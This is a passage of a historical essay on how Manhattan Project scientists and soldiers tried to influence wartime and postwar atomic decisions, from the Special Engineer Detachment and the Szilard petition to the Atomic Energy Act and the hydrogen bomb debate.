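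Seidel puts the share of laboratory staff in uniform at 42 percent, and Y-12's *Special Engineer Detachment*, a history column from one of the Oak Ridge plants, dates that share to the height of the war effort. Other estimates run to about half. The estimates probably differ because they count different groups at different dates. The SED was still large in October 1945, when many civilians were leaving, so a count then would show a higher share of soldiers. A count of the whole Army post would also include military police, the engineers who ran the power plant and mess halls, and members of the Women's Army Corps. The individual peak strengths of these units add up to about 1,200 people. They were mostly support staff, though several of the women did scientific research.

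Los Alamos was unusual in this respect. The National Academies estimate that about 5,600 military personnel were serving across the whole project at the peak in 1945. Between 500,000 and 600,000 people worked on the project at some point, nearly all civilians.

SED soldiers did the same technical work as civilians but lived under Army rules. They slept in barracks and could not bring their families to Los Alamos or nearby towns. After working late in the laboratory, they had to get up at dawn for inspection and drill. They drilled badly, and a visiting general called them a disgrace to the Army after they waved to friends in the crowd at a formal review. SED veteran Robert Holmberg recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Remembering Veterans Who Worked on the Manhattan Project* that "even though I was in the Army, I never considered myself Army."

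Other soldiers resented the members of the Special Engineer Detachment (SED). The SED's rules let every member become a noncommissioned officer, and many received their ranks for laboratory work without basic training. Civilian scientists also got involved in the unit's promotions and punishments, which regular officers saw as interference. Many enlisted men still tried to transfer into the SED.

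### Kistiakowsky's threat to resign

The chemist George Kistiakowsky led the division that developed the bomb's explosives, and many SED soldiers worked for him. Their commander was Peer de Silva, the security officer who had wanted to use Oppenheimer's reputation to influence him. De Silva refused to let the laboratory hire the soldiers' wives. Hiring them would have entitled the couples to housing on the site. Kistiakowsky took the soldiers' complaints to Oppenheimer and then to Groves.

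Kistiakowsky raised the matter with Groves on a drive to Albuquerque. As he recalled it, Groves told him that a civilian had no business discussing Army matters. Kistiakowsky answered that the soldiers were on his technical staff and that he had authority over them. This got him "absolutely nowhere", so he said he would resign, which he called his ultimate weapon.

In August 1944 Major T. O. Palmer replaced de Silva as commander of the Special Engineer Detachment. Palmer let the laboratory's groups and divisions recommend soldiers for promotion. Seidel credits this with maintaining morale, although military and laboratory duties continued to conflict. At some point the Army also stopped the drill and relaxed the inspections so that the men could sleep in the morning.

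The timing suggests that the threat worked, but there is no record of Groves giving it as his reason. Other supervisors had also complained, including the physicist Robert Brode, whose wife credited him and his colleagues with ending the drill. Groves may just have concluded that tired soldiers did poor work. Kistiakowsky had leverage that the soldiers lacked. He headed the division responsible for explosives that the bomb required, and because he was a civilian, Groves could not order him to stay. The soldiers could complain but could not credibly threaten to resign, so they depended on him. He used his leverage to improve how the Army treated them, not to question the work.

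### Feynman's lecture to the computing group

Some soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment (SED) at Los Alamos ran IBM punched-card machines that calculated how much energy a bomb design would release. The Army had chosen many of them straight from high school for their engineering ability. They punched numbers into cards and fed the cards through adding and multiplying machines, but nobody told them what the numbers represented. They completed three problems in nine months.

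When Feynman took over the group, he thought the men had to understand the work. Oppenheimer obtained special permission from security, and Feynman lectured the men on the bomb and the purpose of their calculations. They were excited to learn that they were helping to fight the war. They also now knew what their results meant, for example that a higher pressure indicated a larger release of energy. Soon they were working at night without supervision and inventing better procedures. In the next three months they completed nine problems, working nine times as fast as before.

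One of the soldiers' improvements was a faster way to correct errors. A mistake on one card at first affected only the cards near it, then spread a little further in each cycle. The group used to go back and repeat the calculation. The soldiers realized they could take about ten cards around the mistake, run this small deck quickly, and catch up with the main deck of fifty before the error had spread through it. They could hardly have devised this without understanding what the numbers on the cards meant.

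Feynman said that all he had to do was tell the soldiers what they were doing, but by his own account other things changed too. He had replaced Stanley Frankel, who had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising the group. The soldiers also began running several problems at once, using cards of different colors. The lecture may have prompted that idea, but better management would probably have increased output as well. Even so, the episode is good evidence against Groves's belief that people work best when they know only their own task.

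Feynman's account also shows that knowledge does not necessarily lead to dissent. The soldiers worked harder after learning the secret, and he does not describe any of them questioning the weapon. A commander who feared that informed staff would cause trouble would have had little reason to worry about this group.

### What staff could know and what soldiers could do

The first condition for a staff check is that staff know about a decision in time, and compartmentalization kept most of the workforce from meeting it. Most workers did not know exactly what their own plant was making. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, officials gave employees a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* records that Wilcox, a chemist there, could refer to uranium only by a codename, under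 threat of imprisonment.

Educated recruits could sometimes guess the purpose of the project. A Princeton student interviewed for Voices of the Manhattan Project asked a recruiter for Oak Ridge what the work was and got no answer. Friends in secret work wouldn't tell him either, but they suggested he look through recent chemistry journals, where he read about the discovery of fission. Such a guess might help someone decide whether to join, but it would not reveal a safety problem in another building or a decision that Groves was about to make in Washington.

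The rule also made it harder for staff to reach anyone who could overrule the Army, because Groves applied it to Congress and the executive branch. He said nobody should have access to the secret solely because of an official position. In 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson and other officials briefed seven congressional leaders because the project's growing budget had become difficult to hide, but most members of Congress still knew nothing. Feynman was free to complain to a senator about the administration of Los Alamos, but he could not describe the project, and the senator probably did not know it existed.

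Being in uniform weakened the soldiers' leverage even when they knew what they were building. SED members had scarce skills, but the Army could order them to use those skills and decide where they would serve. The Army also used conscription against people it distrusted. It had the Berkeley laboratory dismiss employees whom the Army suspected of passing secrets, then, where feasible, drafted them into nonsensitive posts where it could watch them. Oppenheimer could do little to prevent this, as Lomanitz's loss of his deferment had shown.

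Soldiers and sailors with outside influence could sometimes get their assignments changed. Edward Wilder, in an appendix to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's history, recalled that the Navy sent about 150 new officers with engineering degrees to Oak Ridge to help with production. Some were angry because they had joined to fight, and a few had connections in Washington. By Wilder's account, their agitation led the Navy to disband the unit in March 1944. Wilder and about 15 others then went to Los Alamos, where he helped make the bomb's explosives at a site with an almost entirely military staff. He and his colleagues believed the work was too dangerous for civilians.

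## Reports, petitions and a poll inside the chain of command, 1944 to 1945

The physicists who bargained with Groves in 1943 did not ask for a say in how the Army would use a bomb. Many scientists had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one first, and by late 1944 that reason was weakening. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left that year when he learned that Germany was not developing an atomic bomb. According to Kirstein's *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, Rotblat faced arrest if he discussed his objections, so he said he was leaving to rejoin his family in Europe.

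Rotblat's departure was, in Hirschman's terms, exit without voice. His colleagues could not learn from it that he thought the project had lost its purpose, and the work went on. Byers (2002) notes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that few others at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue. Feynman told an interviewer shortly before his death that in the rush to finish, he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

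### Szilard's search for a way to the President

The Chicago laboratory largely finished its part of the work during 1944, and its scientists began to discuss what atomic energy would mean after the war. The Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but the younger staff held seminars anyway. One of them, John Simpson, later recalled that security had kept him from knowing that Franck, Szilard and other senior people were exploring the same questions.

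In the spring of 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum warning that use of the bomb could start an arms race with Russia. Szilard (1968) explained in *Reminiscences* that he saw no point in taking it to Groves, Conant or Bush, and that secrecy left no intermediate official to approach. The President was the only person he felt sure he could speak to. Albert Einstein gave him a letter of introduction, though Szilard could tell him only that there was trouble ahead. To Szilard's surprise, Compton, the laboratory's director, read the memorandum and hoped Roosevelt would read it too. Minutes later Szilard heard that Roosevelt had died.

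Szilard then reached Truman's White House through a contact from Kansas City. Truman's appointments secretary sent him to James Byrnes, who would soon become Secretary of State. When they met in late May, Byrnes argued that Congress would want results for the two billion dollars spent, and that a display of American power might make Russia more manageable. Szilard left deeply depressed. Groves complained that Szilard had gravely breached security by handing Byrnes a secret document. To calm the uproar, Compton appointed a committee under Franck to consider whether and how to use the bomb.

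### The Franck Report

When Compton asked Franck to head the laboratory's chemistry division, Franck accepted on one condition. If no other country had built a bomb first, he must be allowed to present his views on its use to someone at the highest level of policymaking (von Hippel, 2010). Franck had worked on gas warfare for Germany in the First World War. Like Bacher, he set his terms before he joined, but his concerned how the bomb would be used.

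The committee had seven members, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted most of its report. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts of fission and Russia very probably had uranium. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe either, because its industry and population were concentrated in a few cities that a surprise attack could destroy. Protection would have to come from international control, which required trust.

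A surprise attack on Japan would damage this trust. The committee therefore proposed to demonstrate the bomb before representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If international control was hopeless, the committee thought the United States should delay even a demonstration, because other countries would start racing in earnest once they knew that a bomb worked. It allowed that an earlier demonstration might be needed to persuade Congress and the public to pay for further research.

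Franck and his colleagues wrote that the United States could still use the bomb against Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps following an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate an area. Their case depended mostly on the postwar consequences. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, a judgment on which physicists and chemists had no special authority.

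Franck took the report to Washington on June 12 to give to Stimson. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of the city, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), and he left the report with an assistant. Compton had attached a memorandum saying that the committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save and the warning it would give the world about future wars. The first criticism was wrong, because the committee had written that a loss of international confidence might outweigh "the saving of American lives".

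It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report. His aide George Harrison told him about it in a June 26 memorandum, but left out its conditions and described it as opposing any use of the bomb against an enemy at that time. Rabinowitch later compared the scientists' position to being behind a "soundproof wall", because they could write to Washington or go there and never get a reaction.

### The scientific panel's answer

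The report was addressed to the Interim Committee, which Stimson had formed in May to advise on atomic weapons and energy. Its members included Bush, Conant and Byrnes. On June 1, ten days before the date on the Franck Report, Byrnes had recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and the committee had agreed. The Chicago scientists may not have known this. According to the museum, Compton reported the decision to them before Franck's committee met, but Byers thinks Compton told senior staff only that the Interim Committee existed.

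The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, who had led the construction of the first reactor. On June 16 the panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb, but it concluded that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

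The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, questions whether these four were the right people to ask. They were not experts on Japanese politics and had not seen the intercepted messages from Japan's leaders. They may not have been unanimous either. On August 9 the physicist Karl Darrow recorded that Lawrence claimed he had favored a demonstration and had debated it with the others for about an hour. Lawrence replied on August 17 that the discussion had taken perhaps ten minutes, and that Oppenheimer had argued hardest that only destroying a city would be convincing. By then Japan had surrendered, which gave Lawrence a reason to play down any doubts.

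The panel was supposed to carry the scientists' views to the government. Compton, the panel member who directed the Chicago scientists' laboratory, also wrote the critical note on their report and then helped to answer the report.

### Two versions of a petition

By July Szilard no longer expected to stop the bombing of Japanese cities. He inferred that a test was near when the Army stopped Chicago staff from telephoning Los Alamos. Franck's committee had argued mainly from expediency, and Szilard now wanted scientists to go on record with a moral objection. He wrote in his covering letter (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*) that this mattered "however small the chance" of influencing events. He pointed out that many Americans blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their government's acts, even though protest would have put those Germans' lives and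 liberty at risk, and that the scientists could protest without that risk.

In the first version of his petition, dated July 3, Szilard asked President Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He called the bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan to the German raids on England (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). But he also wrote that the country might reconsider if Japan rejected publicly announced terms of surrender.

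This version drew 59 signatures in Chicago. The signers included the laboratory's leading physicists and many of its leading biologists, but Szilard noticed that the chemists were missing. When he asked them why, they said the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. Some other colleagues said they would sign a milder version.

Szilard cut the passages about ruthlessness from the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. It also asked that, if Japan did refuse, he weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding whether to use the bomb. Szilard and 69 others signed it. The signers ranged from Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the laboratory,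 to junior chemists and a technician, and at least two were soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment (SED).

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Eugene Wigner, one of the physicists who signed in Chicago, took a copy of Szilard's petition to the Clinton Laboratories, the research laboratory at Oak Ridge. On July 13, eighteen scientists there endorsed the first version of the petition with a different ending. They wanted the United States to give Japan "convincing warnings" that it would use a new weapon if Japan refused to surrender.

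A larger group signed a separate petition at Oak Ridge. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, one of the signers, counts 67 names. The signers asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon, and give Japan time to consider, before using it "without restriction". The petition spread quickly until military authorities stopped it, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed.

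Other staff also opposed Szilard's petition. George Parker, a chemist, and D. S. Ballantine wrote a "counterpetition" in which they accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and invoked families with sons and daughters at the front. Parker argued in a separate letter to Compton that an unannounced attack would help to tame Russia. Their protest is a good example of staff enforcing secrecy on one another, one of the signs of absorption, though it shows the attitude of only a small group.

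The petition never circulated at Los Alamos because Oppenheimer opposed it. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, had a copy and consulted Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes Teller as saying he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of "the right intention". Some histories say that Oppenheimer banned the petition. Gest concludes that he only dissuaded Teller, and cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who doubted that the two men had really disagreed.

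### The Chicago poll

Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who was running the Chicago laboratory day to day, to poll the scientists. Daniels hand-delivered the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some members of their groups. Each person wrote down the number of the option closest to their own view and put it in an envelope. Daniels then collected and destroyed the question sheets. He excluded the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and reported that about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff had voted.

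Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave these results:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way most effective, from a military point of view, in bringing prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
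| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |
| Total | 150 | 100% |

Daniels dated the ballot to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but July 18, 1945, was a Wednesday. The nearest Thursdays were July 12 and July 19. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the first atomic test, Trinity, on July 16, which would favor July 12. The difference matters a little, because on July 12 the weapon was still untested and Szilard had not yet finished the milder version of his petition.

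The wording of the second option is a bigger problem. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean exploding the bomb over an empty area or an isolated military target, or it could mean bombing a city. Wellerstein points out that Compton, in his note on the Franck Report, had used the phrase to mean bombing a city. Compton had already endorsed direct military use, and he told the Army that option 2 matched his own preference. But the voters saw only the short text, and the words "before full use" suggest something less than the destruction of a city.

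This ambiguity let people draw opposite conclusions from the same 69 votes. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who administered the project under Groves, added them to option 1 and reported that 61 percent favored using the bomb in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* added them to option 3 and found that 72 percent favored a demonstration first. The poll results don't establish which group was larger, but only 15 percent chose to leave the method entirely to military judgment, and only 13 percent chose an option that ruled out military use.

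### The petition's route to a file

Szilard feared that if the petition went through official channels, it would be held up until the war was over. Franck and several others would support it only if it went through those channels, and Szilard reluctantly agreed. On July 19 he gave Compton six unsigned copies and a sealed envelope containing the signatures. He asked that the envelope be opened only by someone authorized to open the President's mail.

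Compton sent the papers to Nichols on July 24, with the poll results and a request for speed. Nichols forwarded them to Groves the next day, together with the Oak Ridge petitions. In his covering letter he claimed the papers generally supported the existing plans. He also recommended passing them to Truman with suitable comments, which he thought would help "control the individual activities" of scientists with political ideas and keep them to the proper channels.

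Groves held the papers for about a week. On August 1 he sent them to Stimson's office, where Harrison put them in a secret file. Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany. The museum says Stimson was in Europe too, but Kirstein says he was back in Washington by then, and Gest dates his return to July 30. The United States bombed Hiroshima five days after the petition reached Stimson's office.

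R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded the reasons for filing the petition away in a memorandum of May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the scientific panel, and that sending the petition to the White House would serve no useful purpose, particularly with Truman out of the country. The second reason is weak, because the panel had given its answer a month before Szilard finished the petition and had rejected the Chicago scientists' main proposal.

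### Groves's actions against Szilard

Groves had wanted to remove Szilard long before the petition. In October 1942 he drafted a letter for Secretary of War Henry Stimson to sign, which called Szilard an "enemy alien" and sought his internment. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) reports that Groves did this when Szilard seemed likely to leave the project. Stimson did not support internment, and the letter was never sent.

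Here civilian control restrained a general and protected a dissenter, but Groves continued his efforts. In June 1945 he had a memorandum prepared that described Szilard as an untrustworthy man whom the project kept on "solely for security reasons".

On July 4, 1945, the day Szilard assured his colleagues that they could protest without risking their liberty, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what he and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943. If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves might have been able to charge him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard had mainly worried about a future arms race and had complained about excessive compartmentalization. Szilard had refused to discuss a technical point that Cherwell raised, and Cherwell described his security as "good to the point of brusqueness". The exchange appears in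 *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition, and a local Manhattan Project officer at first raised no objection. Groves then had it reclassified as secret. An intelligence officer guessed in a letter to Szilard that this was because readers might conclude that dissension had slowed the Army's work. The petition stayed secret until the late 1950s.

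The effect on the other signers is less clear. Project officials later compiled lists that sorted them into "important" and "not important" and noted when they had left. Gene Dannen, who published details of the lists with the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. The museum reports that few signers continued in weapons work after the war. Some couldn't get clearances and others had moral objections, so the low number alone doesn't show how many were punished.

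### Why Chicago and not Los Alamos

Workload is part of the explanation. Chicago had solved its main technical problems, while Los Alamos was rushing to assemble the first bombs. Feynman's remark about forgetting why he had joined fits this explanation.

Los Alamos scientists attended the weekly colloquium and knew more about the weapon than almost anyone in Chicago, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their silence. Compartmentalization limited the number of possible signers elsewhere, but within the scientific staff, those with the fullest technical knowledge protested least.

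The laboratories' leaders also differed. Compton disagreed with the dissenters, but he encouraged Szilard's approach to Roosevelt, appointed Franck's committee, commissioned the poll and forwarded the petition. Oppenheimer discouraged the one physicist known to have considered circulating the petition. He was popular with his staff and sat on the panel that advised the government, so his view that scientists should leave such matters alone probably influenced them.

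Comparison with Oak Ridge gives a rough idea of how much the petition's absence mattered at Los Alamos. Scores of Oak Ridge scientists signed once a text reached them, and they might have stayed silent if Wigner had not brought it. But some of them, including Gest's research group, had moved there from Chicago and may have shared its outlook. At Los Alamos, the chemist Lilli Hornig heard about the petition and thought it a good idea, though she believed the military had made its decision long before. Los Alamos probably had other potential signers, but nobody counted them.

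The dissenters had free time because Groves no longer needed most of the Chicago scientists to finish the bomb, but this also meant that a threat to stop work would have given them little leverage. Los Alamos staff still had that leverage in the summer of 1945, but apart from Rotblat, who had left months before, none of them is known to have used it to oppose the weapon.

### Limited demands and a settled decision

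Kirstein argues that historians have exaggerated the distance between these scientists and the government. Neither Franck's committee nor Szilard's petitioners opposed the bomb under all circumstances. The petitioners did not even ask for a demonstration. On July 26 the Allies announced surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have read Szilard's final petition in August and concluded that he had met its first condition, if he considered the terms detailed enough.

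The other proposals opposed using the bomb only conditionally, but they would still have required commanders to change their plan and give up the surprise they wanted. The Potsdam Declaration threatened "prompt and utter destruction" but did not mention an atomic weapon, so it did not give the specific warning that the Oak Ridge scientists wanted. The government also did not hold the demonstration that Franck's committee had recommended.

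It is harder to show that prompt delivery would have made a difference. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, suggests that the bombings might not have happened had the government heeded the Franck Report, but officials could have read it carefully and still rejected it. The Interim Committee made its recommendation before the report existed, and Byers notes that historians believe Truman decided after meeting Byrnes on the day the committee made its recommendation. In March, Groves had told a senior War Department official that backing away from the bomb would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorized the project.

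Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Wellerstein says nobody ever presented Truman with the option. If Wellerstein is right, a petition from Oak Ridge might at least have given Truman new information, but his later defense of his decision gives little reason to think the petition would have changed his mind.

Other dissenters did meet with a president but failed to persuade him. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to urge openness with the Soviet Union about atomic energy, but the two leaders rejected his proposal that September. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, came to favor warning Japan before using the bomb. He obtained an interview with Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured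 Bard that he had considered the question of invasion carefully, and the plan to use the bomb went ahead.

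## Scientists' influence after the war, 1945 to 1954

After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime, and the War Department already had a bill. Two lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had drafted it with the Interim Committee, which had recommended using the bomb against Japan. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill, and on October 3, 1945, President Truman urged Congress to pass it.

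The May–Johnson bill would have set up a commission of part-time members. The Interim Committee had wanted to pay them by the day, to make the posts less "susceptible to political pressure". A full-time administrator and deputy would have run the program. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, military officers could have held both jobs under certain circumstances. A general might therefore have managed the country's atomic research with only occasional civilian supervision. Opponents called this military control, though the bill did not require that officers fill either job.

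The commission would also have owned all the raw materials, plants, patents and technical information. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge complained that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the President for their policies, and that security rules could hide those policies from critics. They particularly disliked the penalties for breaking those rules, which the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

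Many senior scientists accepted the bill. Vannevar Bush and James Conant testified for it alongside General Groves, while Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer considered it acceptable. The last three had sat on the panel that in June rejected a demonstration of the bomb. All five had worked closely with the War Department for years, so its plan may have seemed less threatening to them than to younger staff. According to Time's *Terribly More Terrible*, Oppenheimer supported the bill halfheartedly and warned that its total control should not be a "pattern for the future".

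### The scientists' campaign

May's House committee held a single day of hearings, on October 9. Leo Szilard, Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos sent protests to Congress and traveled to Washington to meet its members. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

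May agreed to hold a second day of hearings, on October 18. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, testified that the bill would drive young scientists out of the field. In November the groups from the different sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small Washington office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of labor unions, joined their campaign for civilian control.

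The May–Johnson bill also stalled in the Senate, where Arthur Vandenberg used a parliamentary maneuver against it. Brien McMahon, a senator from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. The committee's members spent much of November and December learning about nuclear physics, with Condon as their scientific adviser. On December 20, McMahon introduced a rival bill that Condon had helped draft. By then, Truman had withdrawn his support for May–Johnson.

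The evidence that the scientists influenced this decision is stronger than it is for most of their wartime protests. Truman's adviser John Snyder prepared an analysis of the May–Johnson bill that repeated one of the scientists' main objections, that it neglected peaceful research. Snyder wanted a new bill to draw on scientific expertise. But the War Department had also made the mistake of sending the bill to Congress without the usual review by the Bureau of the Budget and other agencies, which gave officials their own reasons to object.

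By October 1945, the scientists were freer to influence policy than they had been in July. Because the public now knew about the bomb, they could discuss atomic policy without revealing that the weapon existed. They could speak directly to members of Congress and reporters instead of sending their views through Groves. Civilians could also return to universities without seeming to abandon the war effort. Fermi warned that scientists could not work for the government unless research was free of outside control, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016). Congress had also not yet voted, whereas the July petitioners had opposed a plan that officials considered settled.

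### What the 1946 Act changed

Groves opposed McMahon's bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. He also objected to full-time commissioners because he believed part-time posts would attract more eminent people, according to the Atomic Archive. He persuaded Vandenberg to propose an amendment that gave the armed forces a formal voice. The House went further and put a military representative on the commission, but it dropped that provision in negotiations with the Senate, Time reported. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

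The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time members whom the President appointed and the Senate confirmed. The AEC took over the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories and weapons. It owned all fissionable material and nearly all the facilities that could produce it. A General Advisory Committee of nine members "from civilian life" advised it on scientific and technical matters. Robert Bacher, who had opposed militarizing Los Alamos, became one of the first five commissioners.

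The armed forces kept considerable influence. An officer had to head the AEC's Division of Military Application. A Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives could examine anything it considered relevant to military uses. It could appeal disagreements with the AEC to the departments' secretaries, either of whom could take the dispute to the President. The President had to approve bomb production at least once a year and could order the AEC to hand weapons to the military. Under Truman, the AEC kept almost the entire stockpile, partly because officials feared that the military might use it prematurely. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how, from the Eisenhower administration onward, the military obtained nearly every weapon.

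The scientists won much less on secrecy. The AEC could release information it judged safe, but everything else about weapons and fissionable material was "restricted data". Disclosing it was punishable by up to twenty years in prison. If the offender meant to injure the United States, the maximum was life in prison, or death if a jury recommended it. These penalties were harsher than those the scientists had protested against, although prosecutors had to show that the offender intended harm or had reason to expect it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also had to report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before that person could see restricted data.

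The scientists' campaign took about ten months and was a successful check by staff on the War Department's plan. The institution they won lasted much longer. The AEC survived until the 1970s, and the civilian Department of Energy later took over most of its functions. But the AEC's aims soon changed. The official history *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972) describes an "inexorable shift" from hopes for peaceful atomic energy to the production of a nuclear arsenal.

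Civilian control may also have made some scientists less willing to complain in public. In 1948 Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois, was furious that the AEC was doing too little to support research. He wrote to its chairman, David Lilienthal, that he would long ago have attacked General Groves publicly for the same conduct. His letter appears in the Department of Energy's *Research*. One letter is weak evidence, but Ridenour's restraint toward an agency he had campaigned for suggests a plausible way scientists could have been absorbed.

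### The General Advisory Committee and the hydrogen bomb

Scientists had discussed the "Super" since the war, a much more powerful bomb that would use an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In August 1945 Oppenheimer sent word that the scientists preferred not to develop it "unless ordered or directed to do so by the Government", as Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight* records. James Byrnes, then Secretary of State, was unmoved.

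The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before many Americans had expected. Edward Teller, Lawrence and others then pressed for an all-out effort to build the Super, and the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin one. The committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met on October 29 and 30 and consulted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military and intelligence officials.

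Eight of its nine members attended, and all eight opposed a crash program. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) began with the technical difficulties of building a hydrogen bomb. The bomb would probably need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that ignites more easily than deuterium, and only a full test could establish whether a design worked. Even so, the committee thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. It could be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and adding more deuterium would increase its power further, limited only by the difficulty of delivering the weapon.

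The members disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the super bomb. The six who signed the majority annex, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment and wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They thought it might become a weapon of genocide, and that using it would mean deciding to slaughter vast numbers of civilians. They answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build one first by saying that an American program would not deter the Soviet program and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against an attack. They also thought the United States could set an example of limiting "the totality of war" by holding back.

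Fermi and I. I. Rabi signed a minority annex. They used stronger moral language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the President to declare that starting the program was wrong on ethical principles and to invite other countries to join a pledge against such weapons. They argued that if another country broke the pledge and tested a bomb, the United States could probably detect the test.

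The members opposed this weapon but supported work on other nuclear weapons. They had spent years helping the AEC build an arsenal, and in the same report they urged it to study how to produce more fissionable material, make atomic weapons available for battlefield use and develop a neutron source that would help with other bomb designs.

The five commissioners also split, three against the program and two in favor. They told Truman in November that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission", according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman asked Lilienthal, the Secretary of State and the Secretary of Defense to advise him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the program, as did McMahon, who had sponsored the 1946 Act and now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he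 had directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

The General Advisory Committee knew about the decision in time and reached the people who would make it, so it met two of the three conditions for a staff check. It lacked the third, leverage, because Teller and other capable physicists were eager to do the work. At most, the advice contributed to a delay of three months. The bomb itself took longer because the design the committee had considered looked less promising as work went on during 1950, and the program recovered only after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in early 1951. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952.

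### The case for overruling the committee

Truman had good reason to treat this decision as his own. Congress had created the General Advisory Committee to advise on "scientific and technical matters", but both annexes relied heavily on judgments about morality, world opinion and Soviet behavior. Nuclear physicists had no special expertise in these subjects, and voters had not chosen them to decide. Truman had heard the objection and was accountable for rejecting it. Letting a few advisers block a weapon that he and congressional leaders wanted would have weakened civilian control.

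The committee's majority also misjudged the Soviet program, thinking it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would produce such a bomb within a decade. Soviet scientists tested a device with thermonuclear fuel in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If the president had followed the majority's advice, the United States might have faced a Soviet hydrogen bomb without having its own.

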